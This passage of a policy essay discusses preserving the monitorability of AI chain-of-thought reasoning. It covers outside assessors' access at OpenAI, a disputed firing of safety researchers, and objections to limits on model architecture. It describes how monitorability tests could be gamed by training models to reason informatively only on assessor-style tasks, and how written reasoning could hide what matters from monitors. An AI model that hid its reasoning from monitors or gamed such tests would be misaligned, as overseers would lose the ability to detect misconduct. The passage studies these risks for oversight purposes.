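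OpenAI now has outside assessors who might be able to verify such a number. On 16 November it signed agreements with four AI safety organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Assessors may receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on what their work requires. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims, including that the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion would be detectable, which is close to the question a monitorability commitment would raise.

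OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, technical obstacles or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A company could easily claim that the number of loops in its architecture is intellectual property. METR said in October that assessors should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee working on similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones is not neutral, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Mowshowitz also concluded that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman pledged in September.

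OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo is allowed to explain how a removal affects its conclusions. An assessor could therefore report that OpenAI had refused to let it verify the depth. In the payoff example, a report that one company had refused would give the other some warning.

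Scores on monitorability tests are harder to verify than depth. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra writes that companies don't yet make structured, standard claims about safety that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. It is also hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at the benchmark. Monitorability tests could have the same problem if a company's releases depended on them. A developer could train a model to write informative reasoning on the kinds of task that assessors use and leave its reasoning elsewhere unchanged. Assessors would have to keep some tests secret and write new ones regularly.

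A depth limit and a minimum score therefore work best together. A model with low depth can still write uninformative text if training has compressed its reasoning. A model that scores well on today's tests can have an architecture that would let a later version reason at length without writing.

### When insiders disagree

Even assessors with good access may not know what to ask for, and employees can help. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that staff help outside researchers find their blind spots. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx also said that no assessor can read the company's internal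 messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Employees have reason to be cautious about such contacts, because around the start of October OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers who had worked closely with outsiders. Korbak had been investigating why Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. Balesni had been leading work with other companies on commitments to preserve monitorability, and he said board members and senior executives knew about it.

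Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR during the Hugging Face investigation, but he believed the real reason was his warnings about monitorability. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing company secrets. Wang said OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three wrote that Wang had been given access for recruiting, had asked for it to be removed, and had reported opening a sensitive message by accident. They also denied leaking the story about Astra's architecture and said the story had damaged their work on limits across companies.

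OpenAI gave a different account on 9 October. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). It denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI didn't explain the further breach, so outsiders can't judge which account is right. Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons not to admit it, but that isn't evidence that OpenAI retaliated.

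The researchers and OpenAI agree about the policy. The researchers wrote that companies should not go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability as long as they rely on it for safety. OpenAI answered that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". Such a commitment would be hard to negotiate without discussing architecture. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Without clear rules, the next person in Balesni's position may avoid conversations that OpenAI says are necessary.

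### Objections to a rule

A rule could keep developers on a design that researchers should be free to replace. The transformer with a written chain of thought is only a few years old, and something better for safety may come along. For example, the Frontier Model Forum says process supervision, which trains the reasoning steps directly, might prove worth using even if it makes chains of thought less monitorable. The Forum prefers written reasoning only until interpretability catches up, and Pachocki's limits would also end at a milestone. Ending the rule at a milestone answers much of the objection, but somebody has to decide when the milestone has been reached. A developer with an unreleased latent model would have an interest in declaring it early, so someone else should decide, using tests agreed beforehand.

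The opposite worry is that a rule about architecture would change too little. Pretraining and reinforcement learning can also make models harder to monitor, as OpenAI's November study suggests, so developers could ban every loop and still see monitorability fall. A ban on loops would limit one cause of the decline and prevent the sudden loss that could follow if a company moved all its reasoning into vectors. To address the other causes, developers would also need a minimum monitorability score or limits on how they train models.

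Open-weight developers may ignore the rule, and they have good reason to like looped models, which need less memory on users' own machines. But their violations would be visible, since anyone can inspect the code. A commitment among the companies with the most capable models would still be worth having while those companies stay ahead, because their models can do the most harm. It would be worth less if an open developer caught up with the technique the companies had given up. The companies could agree in advance that the limit lapses, or goes to governments for a decision, if an outsider passes a stated level of capability with latent reasoning. That would make the promise easier to keep, although it might also give companies an excuse to abandon it.

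A rule that only requires models to write out their reasoning could make people overconfident. A company could comply with fluent text that leaves out whatever matters, and its safety staff might trust the text because the rule exists. So a commitment should require evidence that a monitor can detect misconduct from the text, and specify what the company will do if that evidence gets worse. The company would also have to keep the safeguards it would want if the chain of thought were useless, such as limits on what its agents can access and separate records of what they do.
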